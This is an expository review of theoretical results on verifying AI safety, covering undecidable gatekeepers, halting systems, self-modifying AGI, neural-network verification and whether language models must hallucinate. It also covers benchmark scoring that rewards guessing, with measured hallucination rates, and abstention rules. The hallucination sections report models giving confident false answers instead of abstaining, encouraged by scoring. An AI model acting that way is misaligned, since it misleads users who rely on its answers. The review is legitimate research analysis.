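A gatekeeper can still offer a useful guarantee if it does not have to admit every safe program. Pérez-Acle divides programs into those the gatekeeper must admit, those it must refuse, and safe ones it may either admit or refuse. The gatekeeper can meet these requirements exactly when some decidable set contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. If it may keep a program waiting indefinitely, it only needs to be able to confirm that a program is in the set.

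Some deployed systems already work like this. Linux's eBPF verifier accepts extensions to the operating system's core only if it can prove them safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. With another method, proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program also provides a proof of its safety, and the system receiving the program only has to check that proof.

This kind of caution can exclude many safe programs. Pérez-Acle examined every toy program with three, four or five states. The simplest safe list, which admits only programs with no forbidden instruction anywhere, covered 71.9% of the safe programs with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, the simplest list's coverage of compliant programs fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. These losses come from using such a crude list, since an algorithm can classify programs this small exactly.

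### Two million random programs

The theorems show that difficult programs exist but not how often a gatekeeper would meet one. To find out, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. A basic test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if nothing forbidden had happened.

Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and most of those performed the forbidden act almost immediately. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in the whole collection, and tests of 128 or more steps missed none.

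Running the confidentiality test for longer did not eliminate its errors. At 64 steps or more, it wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. At 4,096 steps, it wrongly rejected 5,434 programs. Each of these programs published the same endless sequence with either secret, but at different speeds, so one run was always ahead when the test stopped.

In a separate experiment, Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers on programs built to contradict them, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran each program for the full limit was always right, while the other seven, including one that used half the limit, were wrong every time.

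Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". The numbers support this for random programs, but an AI assistant does not write random lists of instructions, and its programs may run for much longer before anything goes wrong. The error counts also leave out programs whose correct classification Pérez-Acle could not establish, which may include the hardest ones. Finding no misses at 128 steps therefore does not establish the error rate for AI-written code. As with computer viruses, the worst case matters most when whoever produces the programs gains from a wrong verdict.

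### Machines built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building only systems that always stop, since the proofs depend on programs that may run forever. Alignment means that an AI system does what its designers intend. Melo and colleagues represent those intentions by a judge function, a program that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable.

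A basic neural network always halts, because it carries out a fixed number of simple operations such as addition and multiplication. If its input has L bits, a checker can try all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge function to each output, so alignment in this sense is decidable. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this check is intractable. A text of 100 characters takes about 800 bits, and 2⁸⁰⁰ has 241 digits. They suggest 2⁸⁰ as an example of a manageable scale, but a million computers each checking a billion cases a second would need 38 years to check that many.

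It is also easy to build an AI system that may never halt. A language model writes until it produces a marker for the end of the text, and operators impose a maximum length to make sure it stops. But an AI agent calls the model repeatedly in a loop, which may never end unless it has its own limit. Melo and colleagues propose a step counter or a penalty that grows with running time. The counter guarantees halting, but the penalty does so only if the system reliably chooses whatever gives the best score. Alignment researchers are still trying to establish whether systems reliably pursue their specified objectives.

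Guaranteed halting would settle some of Pérez-Acle's questions. A system that always stops with a valid answer obeys the response rule. The other two rules concern only one or two particular runs, so a gatekeeper could check them by letting those runs finish. Melo and colleagues also write that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable. This is true when inputs have a fixed size but false in general, as an example from Pérez-Acle shows. For any program M, write a second program that, on input n, prints 1 if M halts within n steps and 0 otherwise. The second program always halts, and it prints 0 on every input exactly when M runs forever. Therefore, no algorithm can tell, for every program that always halts, whether it ever prints 1.

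Melo and colleagues' most practical suggestion is to run the judge function on each output as it is produced, instead of verifying the network, and to replace any unacceptable output with a default answer known to be acceptable. This works for any model that halts, if the judge function halts too. The guarantee is only as good as the judge function, which may not match what people want. Brian Cantwell Smith described this gap between model and world in 1985. Melo and colleagues accept that halting does not make a system aligned, so "resolve" in their title is too strong.

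### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that restricting systems to finite, halting machines does not solve the problem. AGI here means a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite its own program. The reply uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem, published in 1950, that no algorithm can determine, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can always determine whether a safety property holds on every possible finite computer.

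The inference is reasonable, but AI systems run on particular computers. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable for any fixed finite system, although checking it may be intractable. A given safety property may also have a proof that covers computers of every size.

Gumbau Mezquita's boldest claim is that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it does. The supporting theorem applies to any self-modification procedure that turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. No algorithm can determine, for every system, whether the next modification by such a procedure will change it from safe to unsafe or from unsafe to safe.

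The theorem does not apply to procedures that never make a safe system unsafe, such as one that lets a system rewrite everything except a fixed filter that blocks forbidden outputs. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that restricting the permitted changes avoids the result, though it limits self-improvement. This concession contradicts the claim that only unchanging systems can have a lasting certificate. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes another restricted design, the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It changes its own code only after finding a proof that the change increases its expected score. A version that required a proof of safety could keep changing and remain certified, but it would have to reject good changes that it could not prove safe.

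Even for the procedures it covers, the theorem does not imply Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that no algorithm can predict whether a system known to be safe will remain safe. In the paper's own example, a system is "safe" if it answers every input, and each change deletes every answer except the one to input 0. Every safe system therefore becomes unsafe at the next change, so a program that always predicts "unsafe" is right about all of them. The undecidability comes from not knowing whether the system is safe now.

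Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having one AGI supervise another would not solve the problem, because any adequate supervisor would itself be too complex to certify. This assumes that the supervisor must work out for itself everything the supervised system might do. But if the supervised system has to supply proofs, a small, fixed program can check them.

Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey found that some impossibility theorems about AI are too specific or have implicit assumptions that limit their use. Gumbau Mezquita's paper states most of its assumptions but leaves several of them out of its conclusions. Pérez-Acle cites a later version of that paper with a more modest title, *Algorithmic unverifiability of safety for fixed and recursively self-improving systems*.

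### Verifying a fixed neural network

The obstacle to verifying a trained network with fixed-size inputs is computing time, not undecidability. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Verifying such a network can mean checking whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output, such as a steering command that takes a car off the road. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that problems of this kind are NP-complete and remain NP-hard for single-layer networks with simple specifications.

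Verification is difficult because of the ReLU units, not the number of possible inputs. Once a verifier fixes which units output zero, the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly determine whether a forbidden output is possible in that case. But a network with k ReLU units has up to 2ᵏ combinations of zero and nonzero units to consider.

Most language models are transformers, a type of network in which each position in a text can draw on information from other positions. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified kind in which each position draws on exactly one other and all numbers have fixed precision. It proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. This rules out a polynomial-time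 algorithm, which NP-hardness would do only if the unproved conjecture that P ≠ NP is true.

Their proof shows that fairly small transformers can count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, where N grows with the size of the transformer. For N = 10, that number has 309 digits. The shortest text that a transformer accepts may therefore be far too long for any computer to store. Deciding whether two transformers accept the same texts is equally hard, so a company that replaces a model with a cheaper version has no fast method that always determines whether the two behave identically.

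Properties of idealised models without these restrictions can be undecidable. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) shows that a model with softmax attention, the usual method of weighting information from different positions, can carry out any computation if there is no limit on how much text it can write while working out an answer. Rice's theorem then applies to what the model computes.

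Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites the results on ReLU networks and simplified transformers as evidence that nobody can guarantee alignment in general. Großmann adds that these are worst-case results and do not make every restricted system hard to verify. This qualification matters because the networks in these proofs encode logical formulas or enormous counters, and a network trained to steer a car may contain nothing similar.

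Real language models also have a maximum input length, which makes verification easier, but still hard. According to *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), certifying that a transformer never produces a given output on any input up to a fixed length is co-NP-complete, even with only two attention layers. An input that produces the output proves that it can occur, and anyone can check this by running the model, but there may be no comparably short proof that the output cannot occur.

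## 2024 to 2026: whether language models must give false answers

It is hard to prove that a language model never produces a particular output. Several papers also argue that hallucinations, which are false answers given as if they were true, are inevitable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, gives a typical example. Researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it replied 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn, but someone who asked only once would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

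There are three separate arguments that language models must give false answers, based on computability theory, statistics and the unpredictability of the world. People often treat them as one. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, relies on the computability argument when it calls hallucination "an innate limitation" and advises developers to manage it rather than try to eliminate it. But that argument gives no error rate, and it depends on an unusual assumption about what the true answers are.

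### True answers chosen to contradict the models

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define a "formal world" in which a function f gives exactly one correct output for every input. A language model is also a function from inputs to outputs, one that a computer can always finish calculating. Training on more and more correct examples takes the model through a series of states. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, in every state, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

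The proof uses the same diagonal method as the proof that no program decides halting:

1. List every training state of every model in some collection, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. The collection can be infinite, provided a program can list it.
2. List every possible input, as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
3. Let the correct answer to s₀ be anything other than h₀'s answer to it, let the correct answer to s₁ be anything other than h₁'s answer, and continue in the same way.
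4. Every state on the list is now wrong about at least one input.

In a stronger version, the correct answer to each input differs from the answers of all the states up to that point in the list. State h₅ is then wrong about s₅ and every later input, so it makes infinitely many errors. The theorem applies to any single model, because one model also counts as a collection.

This proof defines the correct answers so that every model gets at least one wrong, regardless of the facts. If h₀ answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, and that question is s₀, then "Paris" is wrong by definition. The proof shows that for any list of models there is some set of correct answers that none of them fully matches, but not that the answers people actually want are such a set. It therefore doesn't justify Xu and colleagues' argument that the result carries over to real models because the formal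 world is part of the real one. Guerzhoy found the same gap in the proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable.

Some program computes f correctly, but it isn't on the list. If the list contains every model that runs in polynomial time, which according to Xu and colleagues covers all existing ones, then f takes longer than polynomial time to compute. They name some real problems of this kind, such as listing every n-character string that can be made from two given letters. For n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ such strings, so no model can finish the task. But the reply "that list is too long to print" contains nothing false, and it counts as a hallucination only because the definition allows just one correct output.

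Bowen Xu (2025) also makes this objection in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*. Different sentences can express the same correct answer, and "I don't know" is not a false answer. He adds that real prompts have a limited length, so there are finitely many of them, and a large enough training set could in theory contain them all. He is right, and it follows that a model cannot err on infinitely many real prompts. But this helps little in practice, because there are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 letters and spaces.

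Xu and colleagues write that a model can decline any number of questions, but once it answers one from outside its training data, there is a formal world in which that answer is wrong. The same is true of any answer anyone gives. Xu and colleagues also accept that the theorem does not apply to a model that consults a database or a search engine, as many chatbots now do, because it then gets information about f from something other than training examples.

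### Facts that appear once in the training data

The statistical argument concerns how developers train language models. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents and becomes a base model. Later stages, called post-training, turn this base model into an assistant that answers questions.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, which no rule could predict. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example that *The Shining* came out in 1977. A model can learn this only from text that states it. By contrast, 572 < 120,523 follows from a rule, so a model can get it right without having seen it.

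The argument also requires the model to be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability appear, on average, with that probability in real documents.

Suppose each training document states one true, arbitrary fact, and 20% of the documents state a fact that appears in no other document.

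1. About 20% of new documents from the same source will state a fact the model has never seen. To see why, take one document out of the training set at random. Its fact is missing from the rest exactly when it appeared only once, which has a 20% chance. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.
2. A calibrated model must allow for new facts, so at least about 20% of the statements it generates will also be ones it has never seen.
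3. The model can't tell which unseen statements are true, and far more of them are false than true. Nearly all of its new statements are therefore false.

In the simplest version of the theorem, with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of documents and M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. If half of all posts about what somebody ate for lunch state a fact found nowhere else, a calibrated model will invent about half of its own statements about lunches.

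Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude from their title that hallucination is inevitable, because post-training can make a model less calibrated and more truthful. Their theorem also does not explain why models invented article titles, a notorious fault at the time, since a published article usually appears in many places. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

The bound is weak for some kinds of fact, such as birthdays. Every person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the term that begins with 300 comes to 0.82, which would cancel any value of M below 82%. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound also depends on all unseen facts being equally likely to turn up. Without that condition, the error term grows with the number of documents, and for a large enough collection the bound no longer guarantees any false answers.

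*Innovation* adds further lower bounds, while *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the original bound experimentally. Models hallucinated less when the experimenters deliberately miscalibrated them by concentrating probability on facts the models had learned well. The relation between the quantities in the bound varied widely with the type of model and data, so the theorem predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

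### From classification errors to false statements

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues extend the theorem to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They compare writing true statements with the apparently easier task of recognising them. A classifier for this task must sort a mixture of statements, half of them valid ones from the training distribution and half false ones drawn at random. Any language model can serve as such a classifier. If there are E possible false statements, the classifier labels a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and false otherwise.

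Let V be the number of valid statements. The proof then takes three steps.

1. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts a share a of the false statements. There are aE of them, each with a probability above 1/E, so the model writes one of them at least a share a of the time.
2. Suppose it wrongly rejects a share r of the valid text. A calibrated model gives about the same total probability, r, to everything the classifier rejects. Rejected valid statements account for at most V/E of this, since each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest, at least r − V/E, belongs to false statements.
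3. In total, the model writes false statements at least a + r − V/E of the time. The classifier's own error rate is (a + r)/2, because half its cases are false and half are valid.

The rate of false statements is therefore at least twice the classifier's error rate, minus V/E and minus a miscalibration term δ. Pretraining tends to make δ small because it optimizes for better predictions, and if a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements it accepts, a simple rescaling would improve its predictions.

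For arbitrary facts, this approach gives a more useful bound than the one from 2023. The rate of false answers is at least

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question gets an answer only once in the data, and E is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With a billion examples about birthdays, 20% of them unrepeated, a calibrated base model gives a false birthday at least 19% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that does so at most about 20% of the time, so the bound is nearly exact.

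The comparison with classifiers covers other errors too. An old type of language model chose each word from only the previous two. When it had to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", its input was "out of" both times, so it had no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". This is a collision, and accuracy on the pair can't exceed 50%. Encoding can also cause errors in modern models. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has only one. It received the word in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, instead of letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out in its reasoning and counted correctly, so the letters could be recovered from the chunks.

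Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers from a fixed list of questions and answers, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because nobody can find the answers to some questions, though models can abstain from answering them.

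Kalai and colleagues also cite theorems by other researchers showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A system with a fixed list of answers avoids false statements by giving up most of that range.

### Tests that reward guessing

Many language models still guess rather than abstain, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the other gave partial credit at most.

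"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. For t = 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A model with a 25% chance of being right would lose 2 points on average by guessing, since 0.25 − 0.75 × 3 = −2.

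Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports an experiment on this idea. It used 4,326 factual questions and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. To reduce hallucination, the researchers had each model answer every question twice, judge whether its answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. This method would have caught the three different birthdays, but not a mistake that a model makes every time.

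Under ordinary scoring, the method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared about rankings would have had a reason not to use it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method improved the score of all four models at every penalty, including zero. At zero penalty, the models picked the better of their two answers instead of abstaining. Without the method, all four scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

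The experiment shows that common scoring rules would discourage a developer from adopting a useful method, but not how much of the guessing in real models came from those rules. The explanation is plausible because companies advertise their results on tests that use them. It also predicts that models should guess less if the scoring changes, which developers can check. The diagonal argument makes no such testable prediction.

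### Infinitely many errors at a tiny rate

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it. They prove that a single set of correct answers can make every possible language model wrong about infinitely many inputs. No program can compute that set of answers, since that program would itself be a model with no errors. But they deny that this result explains any practical problem, because the total probability of infinitely many errors can be arbitrarily small.

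For example, suppose users choose from an infinite list of questions numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. They ask question 0 half of the time, question 1 a quarter of the time, and in general question i with probability (1/2)ⁱ⁺¹. A model that answers the first m questions correctly and all the others wrongly has an error rate of (1/2)ᵐ.

| Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly | Error rate |
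|---|---|---|
| The first 1 | Infinitely many | 50% |
| The first 5 | Infinitely many | 3.1% |
| The first 10 | Infinitely many | 0.1% |
| The first 20 | Infinitely many | 0.0001% |

The stronger version of Xu and colleagues' theorem guarantees that state h₂₀ is wrong about question 20 and all later ones. With these probabilities, that guarantees an error on only about one question in a million. State h₂₀ may make more errors, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

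Suzuki and colleagues prove that training can always achieve a low rate, given the right data. Choose any acceptable error rate, such as 1%, and any acceptable risk of drawing an unlucky training set, such as another 1%. There is a training method that meets both targets, whatever the correct answers are and however often each question arises, under these conditions:

- The training questions are independent random draws from the same distribution as the questions users will ask.
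- Every training answer is acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues write that it would essentially be enough if the most common answer to each question were acceptable.
- There is enough data. To know in advance how much is enough, the developer also needs some limit on how often long questions occur.

They assume nothing about grammar or meaning, or about whether a program could compute the correct answers.

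The training method in the proof memorises every question and answer in the data. The resulting model repeats the stored answer when asked a question in the data, and otherwise returns an empty string. Very long questions are rare, so failing on all of them adds little to the overall failure rate. There are finitely many shorter questions, and with enough data every reasonably common one will have appeared.

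This memoriser never outputs a false statement, because its stored answers are all acceptable and an empty string is not a claim. Suzuki and colleagues count the empty string as a hallucination unless it is an acceptable answer, as Xu and colleagues' definition would. If an empty string is not an error, the memoriser makes no errors, even when the correct answers are the ones designed to defeat every model.

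This method needs an impractical amount of data, since there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of just 20 letters and spaces. Suzuki and colleagues prove that a cleverer method would not avoid this without further assumptions. If the amount of data is below a limit that also grows exponentially, every method is wrong at least half the time on average for some questions and answers. They add that real models need far less data because language has patterns that a model can learn.

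Their reply seems to rule out the diagonal argument as an explanation for the errors people meet in practice. It does not establish whether any existing model has a low error rate, or whether anyone could collect the data needed to produce such a model.

It is also compatible with the statistical argument, which Suzuki and colleagues wrongly describe as a result about training data that differ from the real world. Kalai and Vempala draw both from the same distribution. If that distribution stays fixed and the data keep growing, the share of documents with an unrepeated fact approaches zero, and so does the minimum hallucination rate. The decline may be slow because, as Kalai and Vempala note, in many collections a steady proportion of the distinct items appears only once, however large the collection gets.

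### When the future differs from the past

Bowen Xu attacks the first condition in Suzuki and colleagues' theorem, that users' questions resemble the training questions. He calls this the "Closed World" assumption and agrees that developers can largely control hallucination under it. But he argues that an intelligent system has to work in an open world, where new tasks keep arising and the future need not follow past patterns. His examples include an AI system exploring an unfamiliar planet, and Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects to be fed every morning until the day the farmer kills it.

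Bowen Xu separates three sources of error. A system may reproduce something from its training data incorrectly, which developers can in principle correct because the data are finite. It may generalise wrongly from past cases to new ones, a kind of hallucination he considers inevitable. Or it may give an answer that is no longer true, such as naming Chang'an, a former capital of China, as the current one. He classes this as outdated knowledge, not hallucination. The distinction may not matter to a person who receives the wrong income limit for a heating grant because the rules changed after the model's training.

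A model's error rate depends on the distribution of questions. In the example of the numbered questions, a model that knows the first ten answers has an error rate of 0.1% under last year's distribution, but the rate will be 50% if half of next year's users ask question 10 or later. Theorems about last year's distribution do not rule out such a change.

Bowen Xu rejects two remedies for false answers. One is to train a second model to detect them, but that model would also have to generalise to new cases, so it could fail too. The other is to have the system say "I don't know" whenever it hasn't memorised the answer. Xu objects that a system told that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2.

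The example supports his argument less than it seems to. The answer to 1 × 2 follows from what the system was told, so the system could give it with confidence and still decline questions where it can only guess. His argument shows only that nobody can guarantee correct answers about an unpredictable world, not that a system must give false ones. Someone who admits to not knowing whether tomorrow will resemble today has made no mistake. The argument does apply to any system that must give a definite answer to every new question, and equally to people. Like the diagonal argument, it gives no error rate.

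### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing directly. Its AA-Omniscience test originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). A revised version, introduced in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include refusals and partial answers. A model with a rate of 59% gives 59 wrong answers for every 100 questions it fails to answer correctly. Lucky guesses count as correct, so models may guess somewhat more often than the rate suggests.

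The first figure below comes from the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October). The "effort" setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Developer | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
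| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |

The diagonal theorem applies equally to every model that a computer can run, so it can't explain why one of these four models guesses about fifteen times as often as another. The test also has a finite number of questions, so a simple list of answers would get them all right. The company took those answers from reference sources and did not choose them to contradict any model. Even a single model's rate can vary. On the current Artificial Analysis page, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate at medium effort is 4% instead of 11%.

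Rates have also changed quickly between model generations. Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, had a rate of 88% on the older version of the test, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose only modestly. GPT-6 Astra seems to have improved mainly by declining to answer questions that the older model would have answered wrongly.

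The statistical argument fits these figures better. It concerns calibrated base models, and companies sell post-trained models, whose training can change how readily they abstain. Incentives probably matter too, but they can't fully explain the differences, since these companies compete on much the same public tests. The differences must come largely from each developer's training choices, although the published rates don't show which ones.

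The rates are of limited use for comparing models, because the questions a knowledgeable model fails are likely to be harder than those a weaker model fails, so the two rates describe different sets of questions. A low rate also doesn't show that a model knows much. Artificial Analysis ranks LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, as having the third-lowest rate, at 8%. On the older version of the test, it reported the lowest rate, 1%, for an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B.

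At the other end, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly at maximum effort, more than any other model. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, also the highest. It must therefore answer about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right, so when it doesn't know the answer, it guesses more often than it abstains. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a hallucination rate of zero.

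## 2024 to 2026: what a system gains by declining to answer

A program that refuses every question is useless. Since 1957, engineers have had a rule for weighing the harm of a refusal against the harm of a mistake. It is harder to determine how much a system can answer if it must never be wrong. Two papers, from 2024 and 2026, use computability theory to set limits on that amount.

### Chow's rule

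C. K. Chow devised the rule for machines that recognise characters. If a program can calculate the probability that its best answer is right, it should give that answer when the probability is above a threshold and refuse when it is below. Hellman and Raviv (1970) state in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* that the best threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a refusal.

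Suppose a wrong decision on a heating grant costs the office €200 to put right, and sending the file to a caseworker, who always gets it right, costs €40. If the program's answer has a probability p of being right, giving it costs €200 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than €40 when p is above 80%. In general, if a refusal costs a fraction c of what an error costs, the program should answer when p is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) also uses c = 0.2 as an example, and points out that the program doesn't need the exact probability. It should answer at both 88% and 96%, since both are above the threshold.

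Suppose the office receives 1,000 applications. The program's best answer has a 98% chance of being right for 700 of them, 90% for another 200 and 60% for the last 100.

| Policy | Expected errors | Files for caseworkers | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every application | 74 | 0 | €14,800 |
| Refuse below 80% | 34 | 100 | €10,800 |
| Refuse below 95% | 14 | 300 | €14,800 |

With these costs, the stricter threshold prevents 60 errors but is no cheaper than never refusing.

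Hellman and Raviv also give a limit on how often the rule leads to a refusal. A system that would be wrong in 5% of cases if it answered them all will refuse at most 25% of them at a threshold of 80%, because each refused case has more than a 20% chance of error. The rule also applies to lossy encodings: if a 6 and an 8 share a code and the best guess is right 60% of the time, an office with these costs should send every such file to someone who can check the paper original.

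Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) showed how to calculate the error rate from the refusals alone. If the office raises the threshold from 80% to 81%, between 19% and 20% of the newly refused answers would have been wrong. The office can estimate how many errors it makes, without checking any decisions, by raising the threshold in small steps up to 100% and counting the refusals at each step.

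All this depends on the program's probabilities being right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that nobody has exact probabilities in practice. If a program reports 90% confidence in answers that are right only 70% of the time, it will give those answers at an average cost of €60 each, although a caseworker would cost €40. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer.

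### Choosing between two treatments

Chow's rule allows some errors, but in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis and colleagues consider systems that must make none. In their main example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver a₁ and a₂ units per second. The task is to choose durations x₁ and x₂ that deliver the required dose, so that a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1, in the shortest total time, x₁ + x₂.

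If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2, the first treatment alone takes ten seconds and the second alone takes two. Moving any part of the dose from the slower treatment to the faster one saves time, so the faster treatment should get the whole dose. If the rates are equal, every split takes the same time, so all of them are correct.

This is easy when the rates are ordinary fractions. It becomes difficult when each rate arrives as a program that computes it, an idea from Turing's 1936 paper. Given a whole number n, the program prints a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the true rate. Many programs describe the same number. For one half, one program might always print 0.5, while another prints 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. An algorithm can compare two such rates as follows:

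1. Start with n = 1 and get an approximation of each rate to within 2⁻ⁿ.
2. If the approximations differ by more than 2 × 2⁻ⁿ, stop. The larger approximation belongs to the larger rate.
3. Otherwise, increase n by one and try again.

The algorithm stops by n = 12 for rates of 0.5 and 0.499. If the rates are equal, it never stops, because a difference might still appear at the next step. The algorithm can therefore confirm that two rates differ, but not that they are equal.

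Reading the programs' text doesn't solve this. Suppose the first rate is 1/2, and the program for the second prints 1/2 until another program M halts. After that it prints a slightly lower number, close enough to 1/2 to fit its earlier approximations. The rates are equal exactly when M runs forever, which no general method can confirm.

### The consistent reasoning paradox

Bastounis and colleagues prove five claims about collections of problems like this one. In their collections, one rate is always 1/2 and the other is at most 1/2, so only one problem has equal rates, though infinitely many pairs of programs describe it. They call a system consistent if it always responds and never gets a problem right in one description and wrong in another.

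They first claim that an algorithm can answer every problem correctly if each problem has only one permitted description. The algorithm uses the comparison above, with an added line that gives all the time to the first treatment if the input is the permitted description of the equal rates. On any other description of the equal rates it runs forever, so it never gives a wrong answer. The proof shows that this algorithm exists, but writing the added line would require knowing which description is permitted.

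A system that must accept every description and always answer will be wrong infinitely often. The paradox is that the algorithm with the added line gets these same problems right. The proof builds two rate programs that make the system's answer wrong, whatever it is. Both print 1/2 while running the system on their own text to compute its answer. If the system gives nearly all the time to the second treatment, the second program lowers its rate by a tiny amount. If the system gives any other answer, the first program lowers its rate instead.

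The third claim is that detecting these errors is harder than solving the problems. Suppose a checker receives the system's answer, "all the time to the first treatment", and a correct answer from a reliable source, "all the time to the second". The checker can solve the problem by copying the correct answer. But to judge the system's answer, it has to determine whether the rates are equal, which would make both answers right, or the second rate is slightly larger, which would make the system's answer wrong. Every checker that always gives a verdict gets some of these cases wrong.

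Random choices don't help. Suppose a randomised checker had a better than even chance of being right on each case. A program could work through longer and longer sequences of coin tosses until those leading to one verdict had a total probability above one half. That verdict would have to be correct, so the program would be a checker that never errs, and no such checker exists. The theorem rules out only a checker that beats a coin toss on every case. It allows one that is right about 99.9% of the cases people actually submit and always wrong about the rest, so Bastounis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that an AI cannot be "almost sure" of its answers.

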